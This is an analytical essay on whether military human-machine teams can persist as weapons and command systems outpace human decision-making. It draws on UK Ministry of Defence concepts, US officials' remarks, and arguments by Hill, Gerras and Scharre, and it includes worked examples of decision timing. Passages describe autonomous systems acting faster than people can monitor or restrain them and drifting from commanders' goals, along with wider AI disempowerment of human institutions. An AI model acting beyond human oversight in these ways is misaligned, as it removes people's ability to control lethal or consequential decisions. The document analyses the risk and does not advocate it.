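# Whether military human-machine teams can survive competition at machine speed

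## Human-machine teams, levels of human control and military decision speed

Human-machine teaming is the practice of dividing a military task between people and automated systems so that they perform better together than either would alone. The UK Ministry of Defence's concept note *Human-Machine Teaming* (JCN 1/18, 2018) placed such teams at the core of future military advantage, but it also described automated systems that act faster than people can monitor or restrain them. These ideas are in tension. If the faster side wins and the person is the slowest member of the team, a state might gain by removing the person, and its rivals might feel they had to follow. Writers disagree about whether this will happen, partly because they use the same terms in different senses.

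### What makes a team

*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the British think tank RUSI and the American Special Competitive Studies Project, counts a human and a machine as a team only if a feedback loop between them changes the behaviour of both. Its example is a drone that an operator sends into contested airspace under rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may fire. The operator's instructions limit what the drone does, and the drone classifies targets by itself, which changes what the operator does next. An artillery crew and its gun are not a team under this definition, because the crew can predict what the gun will do and the gun produces no information of its own that they must take into account.

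Kaushal and colleagues use "teaming" only for work in physical space and call joint work on planning and decisions "collaboration". The Ministry uses "teaming" for both. The broader definition suits a question about speed better because machines are speeding up headquarters work as well as combat.

The number of drones one operator can supervise depends on how much attention each drone needs. In 2016 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the company Qinetiq ran trials, which the UK Ministry of Defence summarised in JCN 1/18. Operators could cope with four or five systems at once, provided that none of them needed concentrated attention. An operator can keep watching four video feeds from drones that circle an area, but flying one drone through difficult terrain while avoiding threats takes a person's full attention and leaves the other drones unwatched. In other trials, operators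 controlled swarms of 80 or more drones when the swarm appeared to them as one object, but a person who steers a swarm this way does not decide what each aircraft does.

The size of a team therefore depends on how much each machine can do unaided. Variable autonomy means raising or lowering that amount according to the task and its risk. In the Ministry's account, operators leave machines to do low-risk work alone and focus on whatever is ambiguous or depends on context. This requires alarms that call the operator back early enough to understand the situation before acting. In its 2022 approach to robotics, the British Army also expects autonomy to vary between stages of a single operation, so a machine might search for targets unaided but wait for a person before firing.

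### One engagement under three kinds of control

Military writers describe a person's place in a human-machine team in relation to a "loop", the cycle from detecting something to acting on it. For example, a warship's radar might detect a missile flying towards the ship. A computer then tracks the missile, classes it as hostile and aims a rapid-firing gun at it.

With a person in the loop, the gun fires only if an officer approves the shot. With a person on the loop, the gun fires by itself once the track meets certain conditions, unless the officer watching it steps in. With people out of the loop, nobody can stop the shot, either because the console has no veto or because the engagement is over before anyone could use one. Delegation, meaning letting a machine take a decision without a person approving it, begins when the officer moves from approving shots to watching them.

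Some invented figures show what pushes the officer from one position to another. A missile that appears 20 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in about 67 seconds. If the computer needs 7 seconds to track and classify it, and the gun needs the last 10, the officer has 50 seconds to decide. At 1,000 metres a second the missile arrives in 20 seconds and the officer has 3. In general, a person can approve the shot only while

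distance ÷ speed > sensing time + human decision time + weapon time.

Vetoing a machine's action also takes time. An officer who has only 3 seconds to do so may in practice be out of the loop, even if the manual classes that role as on the loop.

The radar, the computer and the gun are the same in all three cases, and a setting on the console could switch the weapon from one to another. A captain would insist on approving every shot near a busy air route, but might let the gun fire under supervision in open water after warning of an attack. The loop position thus describes how people are using a weapon at a given moment, and a buyer cannot determine it by inspecting the hardware.

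Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. Thales (2025), a defence manufacturer, distinguishes all three positions, but *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)*, from Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), applies "in the loop" to any design that lets operators supervise, intervene or override. That covers both an officer who must approve and one who holds a veto, although the gun holds fire if the first hesitates and fires if the second does.

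### Automated, autonomous, and who sets the aim

The words "automated" and "autonomous" cause even more trouble. JCN 1/18 defines an automated system as one that follows predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. It defines an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent and direction" and chooses among courses of action without depending on human oversight. People may be able to predict an autonomous system's overall activity but not each action.

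Annex A of the note acknowledges that there is no agreed boundary between automated and autonomous systems. Engineers and soldiers often call a system autonomous when it runs for a long time with little oversight, a standard that a landmine can meet. In legal and ethical debate, the word tends to imply agency and independent decision-making, which no current machine has. The UK Ministry of Defence could therefore state that it had no lethal autonomous weapons and no plans to develop any, while accepting that Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, is "very highly automated".

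The threshold has since dropped. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive to its own staff, describes an autonomous system as one that can act on high-level goals from human operators. More machines can do this than can understand an intent. American usage differs again, with the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) treating a fully automated task as an autonomous one. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018), an analysis by a campaign group, welcomed the flexibility of JCN 1/18 but argued that Britain would do better to spell out the human control it means to keep than to offer another definition. That advice is sound for the argument about speed. It is possible to determine whether a person can still prevent a particular shot, but not from how the weapon is labelled.

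The 2024 wording does draw an important distinction between setting goals, which people do, and finding a way to meet them, which the machine does. JCN 1/18 gives an example of such an order, in which the machine is told to go to a grid square, watch the area, report enemy units, and otherwise stay silent apart from a status message every three days. The machine has wide freedom in how it carries out the order but cannot change its purpose. People can narrow that freedom with limits on place, time or function, all of which the directive lists. The warship's gun is limited in this way, even with people out of the loop, if it can engage only incoming missiles within a few kilometres of the ship.

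Letting a machine choose the aims would be a different step, because it would then decide whether to defend the ship or strike the base that launched the missile, or whether to keep fighting at all. The British definitions do not cover this. A vague task, however, can leave some of that choice to the machine. If it is ordered to destroy whatever threatens a convoy, it has to decide what counts as a threat, and a broad interpretation could lead it to act in ways far from what the commander intended.

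### The OODA loop and the meaning of speed

Much of the case for speed rests on the OODA loop, a model by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. In it, each opponent observes what is happening, orients (makes sense of it using experience and new information), decides and acts. The action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again.

The side with the quicker decision cycle has an advantage because it can make its opponent's decisions obsolete before they take effect. Suppose one artillery commander fires and moves her guns every two minutes, while her opponent needs five minutes from sighting them to landing shells on them. By then she has moved twice, and his shells fall on empty ground, even though his decision may have been correct when he made it. If this continues, he will always be responding to an earlier situation.

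The British Army measures tempo relative to an adversary, and says that fast decisions achieve nothing unless action follows. Suppose an artillery unit must hit a target within two minutes of sighting it but takes five: two to pass on the sighting, one for an officer's approval, and two for aiming, loading and the flight of the shells. Removing the officer cuts the total to four minutes, and the shells still miss. Taking people out of a decision helps only if they are what is slowing the process down, and a force may have slower parts to fix first.

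The UK Ministry of Defence now acknowledges that the model has limits. Its *Developing Command and Control* (2025) finds that OODA-style frameworks broadly suit situations where cause and effect are predictable. For complex situations, where outcomes cannot be known beforehand, it recommends probing, observing the result and adjusting. This criticism applies to the four-word slogan more than to Boyd's full scheme. The diagram in JCN 1/18 labels the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test", with feedback from both to observation, which is close to probing. Under either approach, a side that misunderstands events will make its mistakes sooner if it cycles faster.

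"Speed" also covers three different pressures on people, and each has its own remedy.

Speed of reaction is the time available for one response, as with the missile travelling at 1,000 metres a second. If that time is shorter than a person needs, better screens and training will not help for long. People must then decide in advance, by setting the conditions under which the weapon may fire.

Speed of planning is how quickly a headquarters works out what to do, usually over hours or days. Walker and Smeddle (2024), in *Decision-making*, a paper for the Ministry's concepts centre, write that data arrives too fast and in too great a quantity for human decision-making to keep up. Software can help without making the decision. The Ministry's 2025 concept proposes tools that forecast how other parties will respond, suggest conditions for reaching a campaign's goal, and catch inconsistencies in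 the staff's reasoning, while a person keeps overall control and accountability.

The number of decisions due at once is a separate problem from reaction speed, though the two are easily confused. One of the slower missiles, arriving alone, would leave the officer 50 seconds to decide. If twenty arrived together at the same speed, the officer would have two and a half seconds for each. More officers could restore the margin, as could a single approval for the whole group, but an officer who approves twenty shots at once has judged the attack and not the individual targets.

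### When teaming would be stable

Human-machine teaming is a stable equilibrium if no state gains by removing people from its forces while other states keep people in theirs. Calculating that gain means counting everything the state cares about, weighing battles won against friendly aircraft shot down by mistake, breaches of law and unintended wars.

Let G be the net gain from removing people from the team. Teaming lasts as long as G is zero or less. It is transitional if improvements in machines keep raising G until it is positive. A rising G is not enough to show that teaming is transitional, because G could rise every year and still stay below zero.

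In another invented example, two states each score 3 if both keep human-machine teams and 2 if both delegate fully to machines. If only one delegates, it scores 2.5 and the other scores 1. Teaming is stable because neither state gains by delegating first, which would lower its score from 3 to 2.5. But a state that expects its rival to delegate does better to delegate too, scoring 2 instead of 1. Fear of a rival's choice could therefore end an arrangement that both prefer. If better machines raise the lone delegator's score to 3.5, each state gains by delegating first, so both delegate and score 2 instead of 3. The dispute is mainly about which version of the game real armed forces resemble.

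Human-machine teams may last in some parts of an armed force and not in others. A missile-defence battery has little warning, many simultaneous targets and an aim that people set long before the attack. Removing a person is most likely to help under these conditions. A campaign headquarters weighs political purposes and the intentions of an enemy who is trying to deceive it. It usually has hours or days to do so, so saving a minute on human approval may bring little advantage. Teams could therefore remain stable in the headquarters after they have failed at the battery, in which case no single conclusion would hold for armed forces as a whole.

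## What UK defence concepts say about speed, trust and adversaries

No British defence concept argues outright that competition will force people out of decisions to attack. JCN 1/18 contains the parts of that argument in separate passages on air combat, cyber attack, tactics, trust and law, but it qualifies most of them. Combining them without the qualifications produces a much bolder thesis than the one the UK Ministry of Defence published. The note was meant to inform policy and force design up to 2035, so it does not commit Britain to building or refusing any weapon.

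### A race, and three phases of change

In the foreword, the Ministry's chief scientific adviser and the head of its concepts centre write that Britain is racing its adversaries to find the right blend of people and machines. The competition they describe therefore creates pressure to build better teams. They add that the public will need to debate how far to trust machines.

The UK Ministry of Defence expects machines to advance through three overlapping phases, but declines to give dates for them. In the "augment" phase, mostly remote-controlled systems help existing forces with surveillance, cyber operations and data processing. In the "parallel" phase, more advanced systems work beside older equipment as equals. In the "supersede" phase, machines make "some (but not all)" current capabilities obsolete. One example is an unmanned combat aircraft that acts faster than a human pilot can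 react. The Ministry cites as evidence a program that beat US fighter pilots in simulated combat while running on a computer that sold for as little as $35.

These phases concern equipment, above all platforms that are rare, expensive and hard to supply, and don't set a timetable for removing people from decisions. In another of the Ministry's examples, heavy armoured vehicles become useless because swarms have destroyed their fuel tankers, not because anyone decided too slowly. In the historical parallel, aircraft first spotted targets for the battleship's guns, then fought alongside it and finally replaced it, but those aircraft had pilots. Similarly, a fighter without a pilot could still belong to a team in which a person chooses the fight and sets its limits.

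### Where the Ministry expects machines to outpace people

The UK Ministry of Defence comes closest to saying that human control loses when it discusses cyber attack. Skilled people had to search an opponent's network for weaknesses largely by hand. The Ministry expected software to automate much of that search and to attack faster than "human-controlled defences can respond", possibly by 2020 or soon after. Anyone able to buy or steal the software could then use it. The Ministry proposes a defence that also uses AI. In its closing summary, it writes more cautiously that such contests will be too fast for human-operated defences "alone", which leaves room for people to direct an automated defence, though a person who had to approve each response would be too slow.

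The broadest claim about speed, a few paragraphs later, is that automated systems can decide much faster than people can monitor and restrain them "without the aid of machines". The passage is about online programs whose interactions run out of control, as in the US stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, and it claims only that unaided people cannot keep up. A second program could watch the first and shut it down under conditions that people had set beforehand.

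The UK Ministry of Defence expects the need for tactical speed in battle to favour the side that best organises its "human-machine decision-making". Teams will hand work to machines where the law allows it and the commander judges that the benefits outweigh the risk. The incentive to do so grows once fighting starts, and grows again when AI faces AI. The Ministry expects machines to dominate separate, simple areas that contain only combatants. A stretch of open sea might qualify, but a town would not because civilians live there.

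The Ministry also sees considerable advantages in acting first. A force that places its sensors before a conflict can learn an area's normal patterns undisturbed, then detect an opponent who moves later. But the Ministry adds in a footnote that a force that finds a target quickly need not strike it at once, because it may gain more by waiting and studying the enemy's network.

### Trust and law as limits

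The Ministry expects trust to limit the use of machines as much as technology does. It says trust depends on how well people understand a system, whether they can predict its behaviour, how often they have seen it work, and the setting in which they use it. Large teams are especially sensitive to a loss of trust because, if the automation becomes less reliable, operators responsible for many machines have to check more of them, which increases their workload.

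Distrust of machines is a weak barrier to delegation over the long run, because a good record removes it. The UK Ministry of Defence expects public acceptance to follow as safe automation spreads through society. Trust also varies between states. A rival government that trusts its machines sooner, or cares less about their errors, can delegate sooner. JCN 1/18 does not explain how Britain should respond to such a rival.

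The Ministry considers legal obligations and policies unlikely to give an opponent a military advantage "in the near term", but it gives no reason for this view. The main text misprints the claim as "cede an opponent's military advantage", and the closing summary corrects it by dropping the possessive. "In the near term" leaves the later period open, and the Ministry then singles out systems that support targeting and firing as the ones whose legal and ethical implications need attention. It stops well short of predicting that law will become a handicap.

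The Ministry is warier of rules written before the technology exists. It cites a Nevada law that defined self-driving cars as those that substitute AI for human decisions. The definition also covered ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems and anti-lock brakes, and the state soon repealed the law.

The UK Ministry of Defence suggests that some highly automated weapons might one day comply better with the law of armed conflict, which requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. A state might then struggle to justify not using them. If so, states would have a legal reason to delegate to machines, even without a need for speed or pressure from rivals.

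### Why the Ministry still wants oversight

The UK Ministry of Defence holds that even machines exchanging rapid tactical moves "will still demand human oversight". It says people must notice when interacting machines drift from their commanders' goals, and step in when events exceed what the machines can handle. The Ministry expects the most effective human-machine team to be more likely to win than the force with the newest algorithm, and cites as evidence a 2005 chess tournament that two amateurs won with the help of computers.

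The Ministry also has a political reason for sending people. Allies, adversaries and the public are unlikely to see unmanned systems as a commitment equal to troops on the ground. When the Chinese navy took an American underwater drone and returned it five days later, the Ministry thought the drone's uncertain legal status had probably led China to treat it differently from a crewed warship. This reason would still hold if machines became faster, but it does not require the people deployed to approve each shot.

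The case for oversight is hard to reconcile with the passages on speed, because it shows that oversight is needed but not that it is possible. The Ministry wants people to watch for unwanted interactions "in that moment", while the machines are making decisions too fast for unaided people to follow. Another machine could raise the alarm, but an officer with three seconds to act could not work out why two swarms had begun to behave strangely.

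Both claims can be true if oversight is slower than the fighting. A commander could watch an engagement develop over several minutes, then tighten the machines' limits or withdraw them. The commander would be on the loop for the battle as a whole but out of the loop for most individual shots. JCN 1/18 does not specify whether this would be enough, but the Ministry insists that judging risk will remain a human responsibility. It also warns that software could filter the options until a person only appears to decide.

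The note's analysis covers narrow AI, which the UK Ministry of Defence describes as AI optimised for specific tasks. Its assumptions and deductions "will no longer be valid" if artificial general intelligence arrives, meaning a machine that can do everything a human brain can do, and do it equally well. Today's general-purpose models fit neither description neatly, since they handle many kinds of task but not everything a person can do.

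General AI would undermine the case for human-machine teams, which relies on people being better than machines at understanding context and coping with the unfamiliar. The case for speed would survive because it does not depend on that advantage.

### Earlier warnings, from drones to headquarters

The fear of drifting into autonomy is older than JCN 1/18. The Ministry's 2011 Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, *The UK approach to unmanned aircraft systems*, pointed out that automated guns in Afghanistan were already engaging incoming fire because people had no time to respond. It described the move from a drone that finds a target and waits for approval to one that fires based on its own sensors as a small technical step. It said this would be lawful if the system could apply the law of armed conflict properly, but that doing so would probably be very difficult in cluttered surroundings.

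The pressures the paper identified were mostly mundane. More autonomy would make aircraft more effective, let one operator oversee several of them, and provide a backup if the control link failed. A force could give up human approval for these reasons without ever choosing to do so as a matter of principle. The paper described the role of the person in the loop as already eroding, and asked whether an "incremental and involuntary journey towards a Terminator-like reality" had begun. It called for a clear policy on acceptable machine behaviour before time ran out.

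The note was not settled doctrine. Shields explained in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for the RAF's journal, that such notes are checked less rigorously than formal doctrine and can serve as markers for debate. The Ministry took the note off its website after the press coverage and restored it six months later, according to *New MoD document on use of drones, same old spin*, an article by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. The Ministry has since replaced the note with newer doctrine.

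British assurances also changed. In 2011 the Ministry said it had no intention of developing systems that operated without human intervention in the weapons command chain. By 2017 it said only that it had no plans for lethal autonomous weapons, and it defined "autonomous" narrowly. Article 36 objected that this placed no real constraint on giving weapons more autonomy. A House of Lords committee on AI asked for a definition closer to those of other countries, and several MPs pressed for a change, but the government refused.

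The UK Ministry of Defence's *Future of Command and Control* (2017), a concept note now withdrawn, ranked headquarters on five levels of maturity. At the highest level, software agents would do most of the staff work under human supervision. The Ministry thought this might be essential where decision cycles keep getting faster, as in cyberspace. It also expected the first adopters of decision-support tools to gain a significant advantage, and automation to free staff for more valuable work "if, indeed, they are required at all".

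The same note rejected the idea that automation would simply let each commander control more. A system near its limits might fail completely, or hand the problem to someone who had not been following it, at the most stressful moment. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore wanted systems to be carefully designed and tested in the hardest conditions before they took on these tasks.

In 2017 the Ministry worried that Britain might accept restrictions that did not bind its opponents, especially non-state groups able to turn civilian technology into weapons. It wanted the armed forces to take part in legal debates to prevent this. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2022 warned more broadly that adversaries would use AI in ways Britain would consider unethical. This gives Britain a reason to prepare for less constrained opponents, but it would need a further argument to copy them. In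 December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems instead urged the government to proceed with caution and ensure human control throughout a weapon's life.

### Faster command with people "at the heart"

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2025 concept, *Developing Command and Control* (JCCN 1/25), is firmer about keeping people. It states that they must remain "at the heart of C2" (command and control) because they supply judgement, maintain ethical boundaries and provide resilience when technology fails. The resilience argument would hold even if machines made better decisions, as long as people stayed practised enough to take over.

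The concept discusses machine speed mainly in relation to understanding and planning. It calls for AI tools that help people make sense of large volumes of ambiguous information "at machine speeds". The Ministry adds that some parts of command should do without AI because of its cost, energy demands and the risk that an enemy will deceive it.

The same concept could still put more pressure on human approval. The UK Ministry of Defence wants a "digital targeting web" that can link any sensor to any weapon, with AI helping to identify targets. The design includes the people who decide but shortens the steps around them. In the earlier artillery example, an officer's approval took one minute out of five. If the web cut the two minutes spent passing on the sighting to five seconds, approval would still take one minute, but that would be about a third of the total time instead of a fifth. Approval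 would then be a more obvious step to shorten.

The concept's assurances allow considerable delegation to machines. Algorithms may replace some command activities, and the "overall control" reserved for a person need not extend to each target. The Ministry also calls the "sole use" of autonomous systems for military decisions an "unlikely (and unwanted)" legal outcome, but that statement does not rule out a force in which machines choose most targets while people direct the campaign.

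The UK Ministry of Defence also looked 17 years ahead in 2018 but only about five in its 2025 concept. It described planning for command beyond 2030 as "highly speculative" because changes in technology and the operating environment would probably invalidate its assumptions. It left the detailed requirements for targeting and integrated air defence to further work, although these tasks can allow the least time to decide. The concept therefore supports human-machine teams in headquarters for the next few years, but contains no conclusion about their use in missile-defence batteries.

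### Policy on human involvement in 2026

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so a person need not approve every attack.

The politics around that policy changed during 2026. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records a new prime minister, a new defence secretary and the release of a long-delayed Defence Investment Plan over the summer. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says the new government has "doubled down" on its AI ambitions. When asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI, the Foreign Office replied on 20 October that it promotes "safe, legal and ethical" development and use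 (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). The reply did not mention the rule on human involvement.

In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argued in October that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards put human control in question. In November, in *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) raised the same concern about British plans for autonomous targeting and criticised the Ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, outsiders would struggle to tell whether faster targeting was producing more mistakes.

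## The case that teaming is a stage on the way to full delegation

British policy lets people supervise a weapon or set its limits beforehand instead of approving each shot. A group of mostly American writers expects such arrangements to be temporary. In their view, teams make sense while machines still need help, and competition then pushes states to hand over the remaining human decisions. Few of them welcome the prospect. Their case depends on four premises:

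1. The side that decides and acts faster tends to win, even if some of its decisions are worse.
2. A person who must approve or check a machine's action slows it down.
3. At least one capable rival will delegate to gain speed.
4. A state that holds back alone will lose more by being slow than it saves by avoiding machine errors.

### Why the human step costs more as machines improve

The idea is older than modern AI. Adams (2001), in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, expected weapons to become too fast, small and numerous for people to direct. He thought people would keep the political decision to go to war but probably could not avoid losing control of the other decisions. Six years later James Cartwright, a US Marine general, predicted that decision cycles would shrink from minutes to microseconds.

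Faster machines increase the pressure to remove the person, because the human decision takes up a larger share of the remaining time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a force takes 20 minutes to find a target, identify it, decide to attack and strike, and that a person's decision takes 2 of those minutes. Removing the person would save 10% of the time. If engineers then automate everything else and cut the other 18 minutes to 1, the whole cycle takes 3 minutes. The person still takes 2 of them, so removing the person would now save two thirds of the time.

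Suppose a decision cycle takes 20 minutes, including 2 minutes for a person's decision. Removing the person makes the cycle 1.11 times as fast. If machines have already cut the other 18 minutes to 1 minute, removing the person makes the cycle 3 times as fast. If they have cut them to 6 seconds, it makes the cycle 21 times as fast. In general, the factor is 1 + h ÷ m, where h is the person's time and m is the time for everything else. If the 2-minute decision stays, better machines can never make the original cycle more than ten times as fast.

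Removing the officer saves two minutes in both cases, so a larger share of the cycle does not prove that the person has become a greater handicap. As in the earlier artillery example, the saving matters only if it lets the force strike in time. Against guns that move every two minutes, it helps the force with the 3-minute cycle, which could then strike in one minute, while the force with the 20-minute cycle would still need 18.

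The person's two minutes are not fixed either. An officer can decide while the crew aims the gun, or approve a kind of target before the battle starts. So although the calculation shows where the pressure to delegate comes from, a force can relieve some of it by reorganising the work.

### Faster decisions that are worse

The calculation also assumes that decisions stay as good without the person. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, considered the case where they get worse. He asked how the United States would respond if competitors had "Terminators" that made faster decisions, "even if they're bad", while American machines still only helped people. Scharre quotes the question in *The Terminator Dilemma*, a slide presentation.

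In another invented example, a machine decides once a minute and is right 70% of the time, while a team decides once every three minutes and is right 95% of the time. Both have plenty of targets. In three minutes the machine averages 2.1 good decisions and 0.9 bad ones, against 0.95 and 0.05 for the team. If the harm from a bad decision equals the benefit of a good one, the machine is ahead by a net 1.2 to 0.9. It falls behind once the harm exceeds about 1.35 times the benefit. Wasting a missile on a decoy at sea might fall below that threshold, but shooting down an airliner or striking a nuclear power's early-warning radar would far exceed it.

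Work wanted to keep people in the team. *Iron Man, Not Terminator* (Breaking Defense, 2016) reports that he compared the Pentagon's aim to Iron Man, the film hero who flies an armoured suit with an AI's help. In March 2016 he ruled out giving machines lethal authority, according to a Pentagon news report (Pellerin, *Work*, 2016). But he made an exception for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare.

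That exception depends on speed and does not limit the harm a machine may do. A missile that leaves an officer three seconds to decide could qualify as easily as a cyber attack. As weapons get faster, more of them could fall under the exception without any change in policy. After leaving office, Work told the Center for Public Integrity that people could not keep up with war at machine speed, "so you've got to delegate to machines". He asked at what point the human becomes an impediment.

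Even then he did not predict that people would disappear from decisions to attack. In *Transcript from Military AI Applications* (2020), which records an event at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Work insisted that the Pentagon would not leave a life-or-death decision to a machine alone. A person would choose the target, the type of target or the group of targets, and the machine might then attack unaided. If the person chooses only a type, though, the machine selects the particular vehicles or people it strikes. Work counted this as human control, but it is delegation if no person approves the particular target.

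Work also thought operators' distrust was slowing delegation. He recalled that the United States rushed anti-tank missiles to Israel during the 1973 Yom Kippur War, but that Israeli crews had never trained with them and tended not to use them. He expected the problem to be worse with AI, because operators would have to trust it to make decisions as well as to guide a weapon. A good record could eventually remove this distrust, as it could the distrust that the UK Ministry of Defence described.

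### The person as a bottleneck

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, set out the fullest recent version of the case in three essays published in 2024. They dispute the common argument that people and machines together will beat either alone because each has abilities the other lacks. They reply that this conclusion can be false even if people do have such abilities, because joining a fast system changes the conditions under which a person decides. For example, excellent judgement may not help an officer who has to make a decision every few seconds.

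Hill and Gerras compare the officer to Lucy in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who wraps chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, she hides chocolates in her clothes, and the supervisor concludes that she can go faster still. Hill and Gerras expect officers to improvise similarly, perhaps by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting them without proper checks, or changing the system's settings without permission. Each delay also makes the next recommendation more out of date.

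If they are right, the alternative to delegation is often a team that has lost much of its speed and judgement, so a state would give up less by removing the person than it thinks.

Hill and Gerras's comparison with a conveyor belt fits defence better than attack. A crew under missile attack cannot control how fast the missiles arrive, but a headquarters choosing bombing targets can often order fewer strikes. Hill and Gerras rely mainly on psychology and on the recollections of officers who used Lavender, an Israeli system for selecting targets. This evidence makes human overload plausible, but it does not compare a team with a machine doing the same task alone.

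War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, the first essay in the series, also questions how good human judgement is. It accepts that experts such as experienced firefighters can make fast, accurate decisions, but cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that reliable intuition requires a predictable environment, repeated practice and prompt feedback. War seldom offers these conditions. An officer who makes a bad mistake may die before learning from it, while a machine can more easily survive its errors.

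The essay also cites Paul Meehl's research, which found that simple statistical methods matched or beat psychologists and other professionals at clinical predictions. However, patients do not usually try to mislead the forecaster, as an enemy does when it disguises its tanks. Hill and Gerras acknowledge that expert intuition may prove to be a lasting human advantage, but they want developers to test it before relying on it.

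Hill and Gerras (2024) go furthest in the last essay, *Beyond Belief*. They urge planners to assume that AI will inevitably surpass human decision-making in war, and sooner than people expect. They would test machines against human experts in simulated battles full of uncertainty, and would accept that the sceptics were right if the machines kept failing after decades of honest effort and hundreds of billions of dollars.

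They are more cautious about how militaries will use AI than about what it will be able to do. In the second essay they call lethal AI that acts without human intervention "probably inevitable". But a state could build such machines and still keep people in charge of most attacks, so this is not a prediction of full delegation across an armed force.

### Why a rival might delegate first

Hill and Gerras give three reasons why Russia and China may push ahead with autonomous weapons. Both have shrinking working-age populations, and machines could replace soldiers they cannot recruit. Their rulers may fear a coup and prefer weapons they can control centrally. Both also fear falling behind the United States, and Hill and Gerras expect that fear to outweigh any reluctance to let machines kill.

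The first two reasons support automation more clearly than delegation. One operator can supervise several drones, so a country short of soldiers can use far fewer of them and still have a person approve each attack. A ruler who distrusts generals might also distrust a weapon that can fire without an order. Fear of the United States is a better reason to delegate, but only for a government that believes delegation would help it win.

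American officials worried about less scrupulous opponents well before these essays. In August 2016 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, warned that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage (Breaking Defense, 2016). He did not expect every adversary to take the same care over civilians, and he thought a force that worried less about them could decide faster. The Lifeboat Foundation's copy of the report also quotes Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who asked when people would want to cross the line to machines that kill on their own, and "who wants to cross it first?"

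Kendall later became secretary of the Air Force and put the point more bluntly. Hill and Gerras quote him as saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." He still allowed for people to watch what the AI was doing but warned that they would lose if they tried to intervene, so on his account a human on the loop would supervise in name only.

Submarine warfare is a precedent for abandoning a restriction once war begins. In October 2016 the New York Times asked whether any standard of human judgement would hold against an equal rival with fully autonomous weapons. Peter Singer, a specialist on future war, suggested this parallel, according to New America's *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (2016). The United States had condemned Germany's unrestricted submarine attacks on shipping and entered the First World War in 1917 largely because of them. Yet within hours of the Japanese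 attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. A state can therefore drop a rule quickly when it sees a military need, though this one case does not show that every rule fails.

Hill and Gerras conclude that the United States should lead in developing such systems, partly so that it can negotiate controls from a position of strength. They think arms control will probably fail to stop the weapons but could prevent a costly race. They also expect Russia and China to act out of fear of an American lead, so an American effort to get ahead would give both countries more reason to delegate, a risk that Hill and Gerras do not resolve.

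### A race in speed

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, devotes a chapter of his book *Army of None* (2018) to an "arms race in speed". In such a race, each state responds to its rival's faster-reacting systems with even faster ones, so neither keeps its lead and both end up with less time for human decisions.

Such a race might end in what is usually called "hyperwar". John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, popularised the term in 2017. Chinese military writers have used "battlefield singularity" for a similar idea. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) describe hyperwar as fighting in which both sides respond almost instantly and humans make almost no decisions in the OODA loop. They expect automation on one side to force the other to automate, because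 only a fast, autonomous defence could stop a large autonomous swarm.

Simonetti and Tripodi connect this to a much older argument by the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that when one side uses force without restraint, it gains the upper hand and compels the other to follow. He also held that counterweights within war stop this escalation before it reaches its extreme. The first claim supports the argument for delegation, but anyone making that argument must separately explain why the counterweights would not apply.

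Armies have delegated decisions before when battles moved too fast for central control. In the 19th century the Prussian army began giving its commanders general aims and letting them choose how to achieve them, and the German army later extended this freedom to junior officers. Delegating to machines looks like the next step. But a lieutenant told to take a bridge usually understands why it matters and can abandon the attack if the reason disappears. A machine may lack that understanding, so the precedent supports delegating decisions, but not necessarily to machines.

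Simonetti and Tripodi expect a person to remain on the loop. They argue that automation will speed up observing, orienting and acting, but that deciding will still need judgement and professional experience. They expect senior leaders to take more decisions themselves, because modern networks let them watch the fighting directly. Yet they warn that a state which restrains its autonomous weapons gives its opponents a strategic advantage.

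Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, writes that people remained the sole decision-makers in war through the arrival of firearms, industry and nuclear weapons, but thinks advanced AI, probably general AI, may sideline them. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, wrote in its account of hyperwar that the technology still had "a long way to go". The problems it cited, poor data and trouble telling fighters from civilians, become weaker objections as machines improve.

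*Future Warfare Will Not Allow Meaningful Human Control*, a 2017 article in The Cipher Brief, is one of the least hedged statements of the case. It predicts that weapons will have to act too fast for people to make the decision, though not for at least ten years.

Scharre treats the loss of control as a danger that states can still avoid. The conclusion of his book *Army of None* takes its title from a line in the *Terminator* films that says there is no fate but what people make. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that nobody has a good answer for how states would control escalation, or end a war, at superhuman speed. He called human control over warfare "absolutely essential".

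*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond the battlefield. It argues that companies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. Once machines do the work better or more cheaply, an institution that keeps people in its decisions may lose out to one that does not. A ruler who depends on soldiers, for example, must take into account that they can refuse to fire on their own citizens, a constraint that could disappear if machines replaced them. The paper presents this as a serious risk and proposes ways to measure and resist it, so it too does not treat the outcome as inevitable.

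### The delegation game

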